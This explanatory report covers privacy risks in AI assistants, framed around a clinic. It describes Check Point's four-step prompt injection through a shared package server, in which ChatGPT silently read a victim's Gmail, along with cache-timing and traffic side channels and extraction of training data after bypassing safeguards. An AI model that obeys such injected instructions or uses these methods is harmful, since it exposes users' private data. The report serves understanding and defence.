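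Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them, which is why LiteLLM is replacing its permanent publishing passwords with temporary ones. But an OAuth connection often includes a longer-lasting "refresh token" for obtaining new access tokens, and anyone who steals it can keep getting in until somebody revokes it. Automated theft can also finish within minutes, so even a short-lived token may last long enough.

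Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can steal. If the mail provider can't restrict an assistant to certain messages, the clinic could direct referrals to a separate mailbox and connect the assistant only to that one. The assistant would then have no access to complaints or staff matters, although one successful prompt injection could still expose every referral in the mailbox.

An agent can also have its own identity. Its actions then appear under its own name in the logs, and the clinic can suspend it without locking out the administrator. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can record both the user and the agent acting for them. This helps an investigator establish who did what, but they also need a record of what the model read to tell whether the agent was following the administrator's request or a stranger's email. A single agent account that serves the whole clinic can be worse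 than a borrowed user account if it accumulates access to everyone's mail.

Read-only connectors would not have stopped CoSnitch, which only had to read the victim's mail and open a web address.

A sandbox can block a coding agent from accessing the rest of the computer. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* recommends that the operating system, not the agent's own software, prevent the agent from changing files outside its project, because the agent could get around a rule in its own software by starting another program. It also advises protecting the agent's configuration files, since an attacker who alters them can change how the agent behaves next time. But a sandbox has to let the agent read its project, and developers often keep passwords there.

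A password is safest outside the agent's reach. A separate program can hold it and add it to approved requests after they leave the agent, much as OpenAI's platform does with connector tokens. The agent then can't repeat or publish the password, but it can still misuse the access, because the program will add the password to any harmful request its rules allow. The method also can't hide information that the agent needs to read, such as the diagnosis in a medical letter it has to summarise.

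## Can other customers or network observers learn what was typed?

The clinic shares its AI provider's servers with many other customers, and its requests cross networks that other companies run. Tenant isolation keeps customers on the same servers from reaching each other's data. It has failed at least twice in ChatGPT. Even when isolation and encryption both work, outsiders can learn something through a side channel, where information leaks through timing, size or another by-product of processing.

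### When the separation between accounts fails

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of strangers' chats in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch user data from a cache. The library sent requests and collected replies in order over shared connections. If ChatGPT cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection and went to the next user. This normally caused an error, but if the reply was of the expected type, ChatGPT displayed it.

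Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new chat. The bug may have exposed the names, addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. It was an ordinary software bug that was fixed with a patch, and nobody could use it to target a particular person.

In September 2026, the security company Check Point published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes a flaw that could let an attacker target a chosen victim. ChatGPT runs programs in containers, which OpenAI had blocked from contacting the internet or each other. But programs often need extra software packages, so all the containers could reach one internal server that supplied them. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that the containers' credentials also let them attach text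 to the packages on that server. One account's container could therefore leave a note there that another account's container could read.

The server didn't hold anyone's email, so the attacker also needed a prompt injection to make the victim's assistant put some there. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker planted an instruction in a shared chat, a ready-made prompt or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured for others).
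2. The victim opened it and asked an ordinary question.
3. While answering, ChatGPT collected the attacker's command from the package server, carried it out with the victim's permissions, and left the result on the same server.
4. The attacker's own ChatGPT session picked up the result.

In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT read the victim's Gmail this way while giving a normal answer to an unrelated question. The only sign was a label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after the data had been taken. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the attacker could reach whatever the victim had shared with the assistant, including the conversation itself and connected services such as Google Drive and Microsoft Teams. If the clinic's administrator had opened a malicious "referral letter summariser", the attacker could have reached the whole connected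 mailbox. Blocking the containers' internet access didn't prevent the attack, because the data moved from one ChatGPT account to another inside OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shut the server down, and *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the channel was already gone when Check Point finished its report. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point also claims that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents originated from the same internal service. The press reports describe Check Point's own tests and mention no real victims.

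The attack was practical for someone who could get a victim to open a shared chat, which isn't much harder than getting them to click a link. Customers could not have found the flaw themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is meant to prevent flaws like this one, since a service that every account can write to is a possible route between accounts.

Even a visible leak can be hard to recognise. If the clinic's summary mentions a patient whom nobody there has heard of, the name may have come from another customer's data, but language models also generate convincing false names, dates and diagnoses. Confirming that the person exists doesn't prove a leak, because the model could have found the name on a web page or produced a common one by chance. The administrator can only save the conversation and report it, but the provider can compare the answer with its records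 of what the model received.

### How a shared cache can confirm a guess

The key-value states that a provider caches for each token of a prompt depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can reuse the states for those tokens and calculate only the rest, so the reply to the second prompt starts sooner. Only identical beginnings save time, because a different first word changes all the states after it.

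If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it, and the researchers measured the time until the first token of the reply. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. Because the letters were random, an accidental match with a real customer's prompt was almost impossible.

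Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. It shared cached prompts for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organisation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Haiku. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The attack can confirm a guess but is very bad at revealing unknown text. Gu and colleagues tried to work out prompts token by token and failed, because one extra cached token saves too little time to measure reliably. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, since the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache.

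To check whether the clinic had received a letter about a particular patient, an attacker would have to reproduce exactly everything before the patient's name, including the product's hidden instructions, the tool definitions, the administrator's request and all spacing. This is close to impossible for a one-off letter. The attack is more plausible against a standard form with a few blanks, if the attacker knows the rest of the prompt and has a short list of candidates for each blank. A company might also worry that a competitor could check whether it had sent a particular document.

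Most large providers now keep separate caches for each organisation, workspace or account. This stops strangers from exploiting a shared cache, though colleagues in one organisation may still share one. The separation also fails if an intermediary sends many customers' requests through one account. Fahey (2026) tested this in *CacheProbe* with OpenRouter, an intermediary that by default used its own credentials with each provider, so the provider treated all OpenRouter users as one customer.

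| Provider | Sharing between accounts when used directly | Sharing between OpenRouter users, default settings | Sharing when users supply their own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | None detected | Reported in 100% of tests | None detected |
| Fireworks | None detected | Clear difference in timing | None detected |
| OpenAI | None detected | Reported in 4.8% of tests | None detected |

Groq and OpenAI stated in each response how many tokens came from the cache, so an attacker didn't need to time the replies. Fahey ran the tests in November and December 2025 on one model per provider. OpenRouter acknowledged the findings, but Fahey reports no fix.

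### Can a provider share a cache and hide it?

Sharing saves providers a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a common cache without the leak. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why the obvious fix, delaying replies that use cached text until they take as long as any other, isn't enough. A server works through its queue in steps, and when it skips part of one prompt, every request waiting behind that prompt moves forward. On an otherwise idle test server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

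In Sun and Xiao's attack, the attacker sends the guess in the middle of a burst of small requests and counts how many steps the small ones take. Delaying the reply to the guess doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't need that reply. Sun and Xiao measured success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it wasn't. A coin toss would score 0 and a perfect attack 1. When they replayed real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity, a single guess of 256 tokens or more scored at least 0.98.

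Random delays help only if they are long. Lowering the score to 0.1 on an idle server took an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the time the attacker was trying to detect. The attack requires that no other customer's request arrive during the burst, which becomes unlikely on a busy server. If a provider spreads requests over many servers without regard to their caches, each guess tests only the server it reaches.

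*Mirage* (2026) proposes a lower-overhead defence that delays groups of requests that look like an attack because they probe the same beginning, without delaying ordinary customers' replies. This should stop an attacker who needs many similar guesses, but it is less likely to catch Sun and Xiao's method, which needs one guess and takes its measurements from unrelated requests.

Sun and Xiao also prove more generally that if customers get faster replies because of text other customers sent, the speed reveals information about that text. A provider that allows no leak can still save computation by sharing a cache between customers, but it can't use the saved time to reply faster. They therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust each other. This gives up little of the benefit of sharing in a case like the clinic's, because hardly anyone else's prompts begin with the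 same long text.

### What the size of encrypted messages gives away

The network observer has no account and can't send guesses, but can measure the length of each TLS-encrypted record. Most assistants stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading. This makes the record lengths much more revealing than they would be if each reply arrived in one piece.

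With the usual ciphers, TLS 1.3 adds 22 bytes to each record: 5 for a header, 1 for the content type and 16 for a code that detects tampering. If an assistant sends each token in its own record with nothing else in it, records of 25, 27 and 23 bytes contain 3, 5 and 1 bytes of text. A byte of English text is normally one character, so the tokens could be "Her", " rash" (including the space) and ".", or equally "His", " knee" and ".".

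Services add labels to each token, but these usually have a fixed length. An attacker can learn that length from an ordinary account and subtract it. Some services used to send the whole reply so far in each message, so the attacker could subtract the size of each message from the next.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed sentences from such lengths. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities, since a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into text, using the previous sentence as context. They also trained it on sample replies from the assistant under attack, because assistants reuse the same phrases. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. The technique worked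 on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers listed several other products, including Claude, as vulnerable.

The method recovers the assistant's replies, not the user's prompts, but in the clinic's case the reply summarizes the letter. Stock phrases such as "The patient was referred for" are the easiest to recover. A surname or a date of birth is probably the hardest, because neither the assistant's style nor the surrounding sentence narrows it down much.

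### Whisper Leak and the problem of rare topics

*Whisper Leak*, published in November by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), describes a less ambitious attack that detects whether a conversation is about a chosen topic, without recovering its text. The attack also works on many services that send several tokens at a time. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to identify conversations about the legality of money laundering from the sizes and timing of the records. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

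Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags, across every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. It scored between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models and between 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

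These scores come from a collection in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. An internet company watching its customers would see very few such conversations, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision.

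That figure is much less certain than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations. For four of the models, projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% if the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth, and a single false alarm in a test of that size is enough to cause the drop. Zero false alarms in 2,300 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of about 13 in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would get about 65 false alarms for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution because real traffic may differ from their test.

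The classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer who watches the same person for weeks can combine weak evidence from many conversations. False alarms may also matter little to the observer. For example, a police force could use the results to choose whom to investigate further, even though this would harm the people it wrongly picked out.

Microsoft says that a state with access to an internet provider, someone on the local network, or someone on the same Wi-Fi router could watch the traffic. Its main concern is oppressive governments looking for people who discuss protests, banned material, elections or journalism. Topic detection is a smaller risk for the clinic, because anyone watching its connection already knows that it is a clinic and would learn little from detecting that a conversation concerns a patient.

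### Do padding and batching work?

Providers can disguise a streamed response by adding random text to each message (padding), sending several tokens together (batching), or mixing in fake messages (injection). McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing unchanged |
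| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested, where sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But larger batches aren't always enough. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored over 83%. Random padding leaves a pattern partly because the random amounts tend to average out over a long reply.

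Cloudflare introduced padding after Weiss and colleagues' attack. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have deployed defences against Whisper Leak, and that there is no sign anyone has used the attack on real victims. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that other providers declined to act or didn't reply. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Their employer sells one of the padded services, but the rarity of the targeted topics supports their view, because a classifier looking for rare topics already raises many false alarms and would stop being useful if padding made it much less accurate.

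*NetEcho* (2025) reaches a far more pessimistic conclusion. It tested the defences in seven mainstream deployments, found them ineffective, and reports recovering both prompts and replies with an average success rate of 95%. These results don't cover versions of the defences released after the paper's publication in October 2025. The attack also relies on matching traffic to conversations the attacker has already collected, so it should work well for common questions but less well for one patient's details, which won't be in anyone's collection.

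The 2026 research confirms that streamed traffic still has recognisable patterns, but it provides little evidence on whether the providers' fixes work. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier used only the encrypted traffic, and it identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request with 76.7% accuracy. Guessing among the six types would be right about 17% of the time. They ran downloadable models on their own server, so the results don't measure the effect of the padding that OpenAI or Microsoft uses. The types were also broad, such as "summarization" and "code generation", so an observer of the clinic might learn that somebody had asked for a summary.

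Agents may reveal more, because each task produces a characteristic series of calls to the model. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. An observer who could watch only one agent could still learn something about the task. In all these tests, the classifier chose from a fixed list of possibilities it had trained on, an advantage a real observer rarely has.

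*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which examines traffic analysis as a way for companies to find unapproved AI agents, describes the method's requirements and limits. The observer needs a recording point on the network and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the person or program responsible. A government can do all this for a topic it cares about. A thief who wants patient records has much easier options, such as emailing the clinic a prompt injection.

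Someone who has to worry about a government can't tell from the screen whether a product pads its messages. Padding every message to the same size and sending at a constant rate would give strong protection, but it uses more bandwidth and slows the reply. A product could also send the reply in one piece only once it is complete, which would hide the length of each token but still reveal roughly how long the reply was.

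## Can a model give away data it was trained on?

When the clinic's assistant summarises the referral letter, the model reads the letter in its context window but is not changed by it. If the assistant mentions the same patient next week, the details probably came from the chat history, a saved memory or a new search of the mailbox.

Text becomes part of a model only through training, which adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output. Customers of the same model use the same weights. If a provider trained on the letter, the patient's details could in principle appear in another customer's chat without any break-in. Deleting the letter from the mailbox afterward would not change the weights.

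A search index is separate from the weights, and its owner can delete it. But it may hold more readable information than its owner expects.

### Recovering text from an index

Many indexes store an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each chunk of text. Some companies keep only the embeddings and assume that nobody can turn them back into words.

An attacker can use two models to recover text from a stolen embedding. The first model guesses the text. The attacker then computes the embedding of that guess, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct it. Repeating this brings the guess closer to the original. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that researchers could recover 50% to 70% of a sentence's words in 2020, and 92% of 32-token texts exactly by 2023.

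*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the 2023 method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related requests from an OpenAI model's embeddings and 31.6% from a Mistral model's. The requests were often formulaic questions about symptoms, so these rates may not apply to clinical letters. The study did not measure how often the method recovered names and numbers.

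Adding random noise to the embeddings makes recovery harder, but it also distorts the meaning that the search relies on. Another proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling the embeddings to a standard length.

These attacks matter most when a product stores embeddings without the text. OpenAI's synced connectors also store the text chunks, so a thief with access to that store could read the text directly instead of reconstructing it from the embeddings.

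### Why models memorise some text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each actual next token in a text more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, this means reducing the loss, −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). General patterns are enough to predict most of a sentence such as "The patient was referred for further tests", but they can't predict a random reference number, so the model can lower its loss on that number only by memorising it. Repetition makes memorisation more likely because training on each copy adjusts the weights in the same direction.

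*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that training data could be extracted from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. The researchers generated 600,000 samples and looked for text that the model predicted unusually well. One measure was perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token. But simple sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, also have low perplexity, so the researchers compared it with other measures, such as how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. Text that had low perplexity but was hard to compress was more likely to be memorised.

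The researchers selected 1,800 samples and checked them with OpenAI's help. Of these, 604 contained memorised text, including 16 with the contact details of private individuals. With the best combination of methods, 67% of the selected samples contained memorised text.

Carlini and colleagues also tested web addresses that appeared repeatedly in a single document. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every tested address that appeared at least 33 times, but none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest model reproduced none without extra help. A single referral letter is therefore at fairly low risk, but a patient's name and diagnosis are at greater risk if they recur in replies, test results and later letters.

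### Extracting text from commercial assistants

Chat training teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text it receives. As a result, the model reproduces memorised passages much less often in ordinary use, but they remain in its weights.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 Turbo model by asking it to repeat one word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact copies of at least 50 tokens. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal details. They did not find that the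 attack worked on other companies' commercial models. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

Later models had more safeguards, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still recovered long passages from four of them in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. In most of their experiments with other books, they recovered 10% or less.

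All four companies have since released newer models. The results show that commercial safeguards did not reliably block memorised text. They give little evidence of whether a model would reveal private chats, because copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, while the clinic's letter might appear in the training data once.

A model can also correctly complete a passage from its training data without having memorized it, because some text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a model on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable passages written later. The model correctly completed 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were predictable text. Similarly, a model that completes "no known drug" with "allergies"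 has not revealed anything about a patient.

Cooper and colleagues found that a model can show signs of having memorised a long passage from a book even when it assigns that passage a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable new text is less probable still. Nobody could extract such a passage by asking repeatedly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and tests, so they do not give the chance that a stranger could obtain a particular letter.

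### Models trained on patient records

The risk is much greater when developers train a model on medical notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued training a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 American patients. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much the prompt revealed about them.

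With only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the model did little better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. The next test used details that might appear in an appointment reminder: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location. With these, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's records. On average, these notes drew on 2.81 different records.

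The researchers used AUC to measure how well the output separated patients who had a diagnosis from those who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Among generated notes that mentioned the condition, AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. It was 0.29 and 0.32 lower, respectively, for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so the model was not just inferring the diagnoses from age and sex.

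About 36% of the copied tokens were harmless standard wording, such as lists of symptoms a patient didn't have. But doctors also copy private details from one note to the next, which probably made the model more likely to memorise them.

This was a severe test because the researchers left names in the notes, chose patients with sensitive diagnoses, trained the model on the data three times, and did not give it any chat training. The test shows that serious leaks are possible, but it doesn't show that every medical model has them.

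*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examines fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular job. The researchers fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital reports. The reports contained patients' names, but the plans the models had to produce did not. The researchers then gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter, and asked it to continue.

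Fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91 for one small model, but the number of different names stayed at 15. For a larger model, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often names appeared in the output, so a name's context also seems to matter. A developer therefore can't assume that a name is safe because it is rare, or because the model never has to write it.

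### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive by itself. If a developer trained a model only on letters from an HIV clinic, proof that the training data included someone's letter would reveal that the person was a patient there.

In a strong attack, the attacker trains many similar "reference" models, some with the record and some without it. The attacker compares how well each group predicts the record, then checks which group the target model resembles. This takes a great deal of computation for a large language model, so many researchers have used simpler measures, such as whether the target model predicts the text unusually well.

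Some simpler attacks appeared to work well because of a flaw in the tests. Researchers had compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text published afterwards, and the two differed in subject and wording. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets they examined, using a classifier that counted words without using the language model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise found that one well-known attack was distinguishing older topics from newer ones rather than detecting training data.

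*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for why these attacks perform poorly in fairer tests. A model that sees each text once among billions may retain little trace of it, and much of the text outside the training data closely resembles text inside it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier attacks had been too weak. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to one billion parameters. With realistic training, the strong attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, training with two passes over half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An average can hide a few highly exposed records, and they found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text's membership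 and how easily they could extract the text. A weak membership attack therefore does not prove that a model is safe.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

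S could be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a patient has HIV. Suppose training without the patient's letter has a 1% chance of producing such a model. With ε = 2, including the letter can raise that chance to at most about 7.4% plus δ, since e² ≈ 7.4. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. If δ is negligible and an attacker initially sees a 50% chance that the letter was in the training data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 88%. An initial estimate of 1% can rise to at most about 7%.

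Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the weights in a training step, then adding random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from start to finish. Its privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The noise made the model much less capable than Google's ordinary model of the same size:

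| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without the guarantee | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, but it detected no memorisation when it tested the model on roughly a million training samples.

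The guarantee covers individual sequences rather than people. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. By the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the guarantee is then almost meaningless. It also weakens for a patient who appears in 20 different letters, unless the developer treats all of that patient's records as one unit.

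In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages that appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, while the ordinary Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. They did not compare these results with similar passages from outside the training data, so some of the completions may have been good predictions rather than memorized text. Still, the results fit the privacy guarantee, which is weakest for repeated text.

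### How a chat could reach the weights

A chat can reach a model's weights only if a company uses it for training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user turned off "Improve the model for everyone". Google also trained on chats from its consumer Gemini app by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans for permission, with the setting already switched on.

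All three companies, and Microsoft for 365 Copilot, promised not to train their general models on data from their main business plans unless the customer agreed. Companies can change their defaults, as Anthropic did, so the clinic needs to check its plan's current terms. If a staff member pastes the letter into a personal account, the clinic's business contract doesn't protect it there.

An opt-out mainly affects future training. Anthropic stated in 2025 that opting out would stop it from using stored chats in new training runs, but would not remove them from runs under way or from finished models. OpenAI could use a whole conversation for training if the user rated an answer in it with a thumbs up or down, even after an opt-out.

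Later training may hide old data without erasing it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small models to associate people with their email addresses, then trained them on other text until they recalled fewer addresses. Fine-tuning the models on their own guesses restored some of the lost recall. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses and did not rise in one that hadn't. The attack was much less effective when the paired information was random, and the attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, which ordinary chat users can't do.

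For most users of a commercial assistant, training data extraction is much less of a threat than prompt injection or a stolen access token. The company has to train on the letter, the model has to memorise it, and a stranger has to find a prompt that brings it out and recognise the result as genuine. A successful prompt injection can steal today's letter within minutes. None of the extraction studies described here recovered a private conversation from a commercial assistant.

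The risk changes if the clinic's software supplier fine-tunes a model on its customers' letters. If several clinics share that model, a receptionist at one might be able to extract a patient's diagnosis by giving the model only an appointment reminder from another clinic.

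## What do trackers, browser extensions and shared links expose?

A chat can also leak from the web page that displays it, even if the model works perfectly and no company trains on the text. AI assistants usually run in web pages that load scripts (small programs) from other companies to count visits, measure advertising or provide a help window. Unlike a router or model host, which needs the prompt to produce an answer, these scripts play no part in answering, but they can often read the chat.

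### How a script reads a chat

When a page loads a script from another company, the browser normally gives it the same access to the page as the product's own code. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the browser has to decrypt the text to display it. A Content Security Policy doesn't block trackers that the provider has put on its list of permitted sites. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) counted 56 outside domains on Claude's list and 66 on that of You.com, another assistant, though a listed domain doesn't necessarily collect anything.

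Analytics and advertising scripts, such as Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel, typically report the title and address of each page a visitor opens. Page titles reveal little on most websites, but many AI products give each chat its own page and generate the title from the conversation so that users can find it again. The scripts may then report a title such as "Anxiety and sleep medication". Some products also put the user's words in the page's address.

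Session replay scripts record the contents of a page and what the visitor does there, so that developers can play the visit back and look for problems. Microsoft Clarity, a common one, can read the visible text and the contents of text boxes. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and found that three sent Clarity the question and parts of the answer.

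The clinic's request would probably produce a harmless title such as "Referral letter summary", but a session replay script could still record the summary itself, including the diagnosis.

### Trackers on 42 platforms

In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues tested 25 general assistants and 17 products for education, health or legal advice. They worked from the eastern United States, used free accounts and accepted all cookies. They asked the general assistants about the weather, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then switched between the two chats. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompts and chat titles.

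Of the 42 platforms, 21 sent chat titles to tracking companies and nine sent prompts word for word. The general assistants accounted for 13 of the first group and four of the second. You.com, which put the prompt in the page's address, sent Google an average of 92 requests containing each prompt. The specialist products varied widely:

| Type of product | Sent titles | Sent prompts | Average requests to trackers per product | Share of those requests with a title, prompt or email address |
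|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5 | 4 | 367 | 24% |
| Health | 1 | 1 | 124 | 3% |
| Legal | 2 | 0 | 317 | 9% |

The only health product was the companion mode of iAsk, whose ordinary mode counts as an education product. Bekos and colleagues give an example of a leaked health prompt in which the user describes feeling anxious and sleeping badly. They write that legal products sent prompts about a user's immigration status, but their breakdown by product lists only titles and email addresses for those products. Each group contains so few products that the differences between groups may reflect individual companies. For example, SciSpace, a research assistant, made about 80% of the leaking requests in the education group.

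A chat title is more sensitive when the recipient knows who the user is. Eleven of the 13 leaking general assistants also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and for eight of them, one company received both the address and part of the conversation. All eight leaking specialist products sent the address, and for seven of them, one company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, put the chat's title and the user's address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In some other cases, the address and the conversation data arrived separately with no shared identifier, so the company could only have matched them by less certain means, such as the user's IP address.

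Many products sent a hash of the address, a fixed-length code calculated from it. This offers little privacy because the same address always gives the same code, so an advertising company that already knows the address can calculate the code and find the match. The health product that leaked an address didn't hash it.

Bekos and colleagues looked for what triggered each leak using VisibleV8, a modified browser that logs what every script reads and sends. They ran separate sessions for submitting a prompt, opening an old chat, deleting a chat, scrolling and clicking a button. Of the nine general assistants they tested this way, six leaked when the user submitted a prompt and all nine when the user opened an old chat. The product often hasn't written the chat's title when the trackers first report the page, but the title is there when the user returns. On Writesonic, deleting a chat also sent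 its title to Google Analytics.

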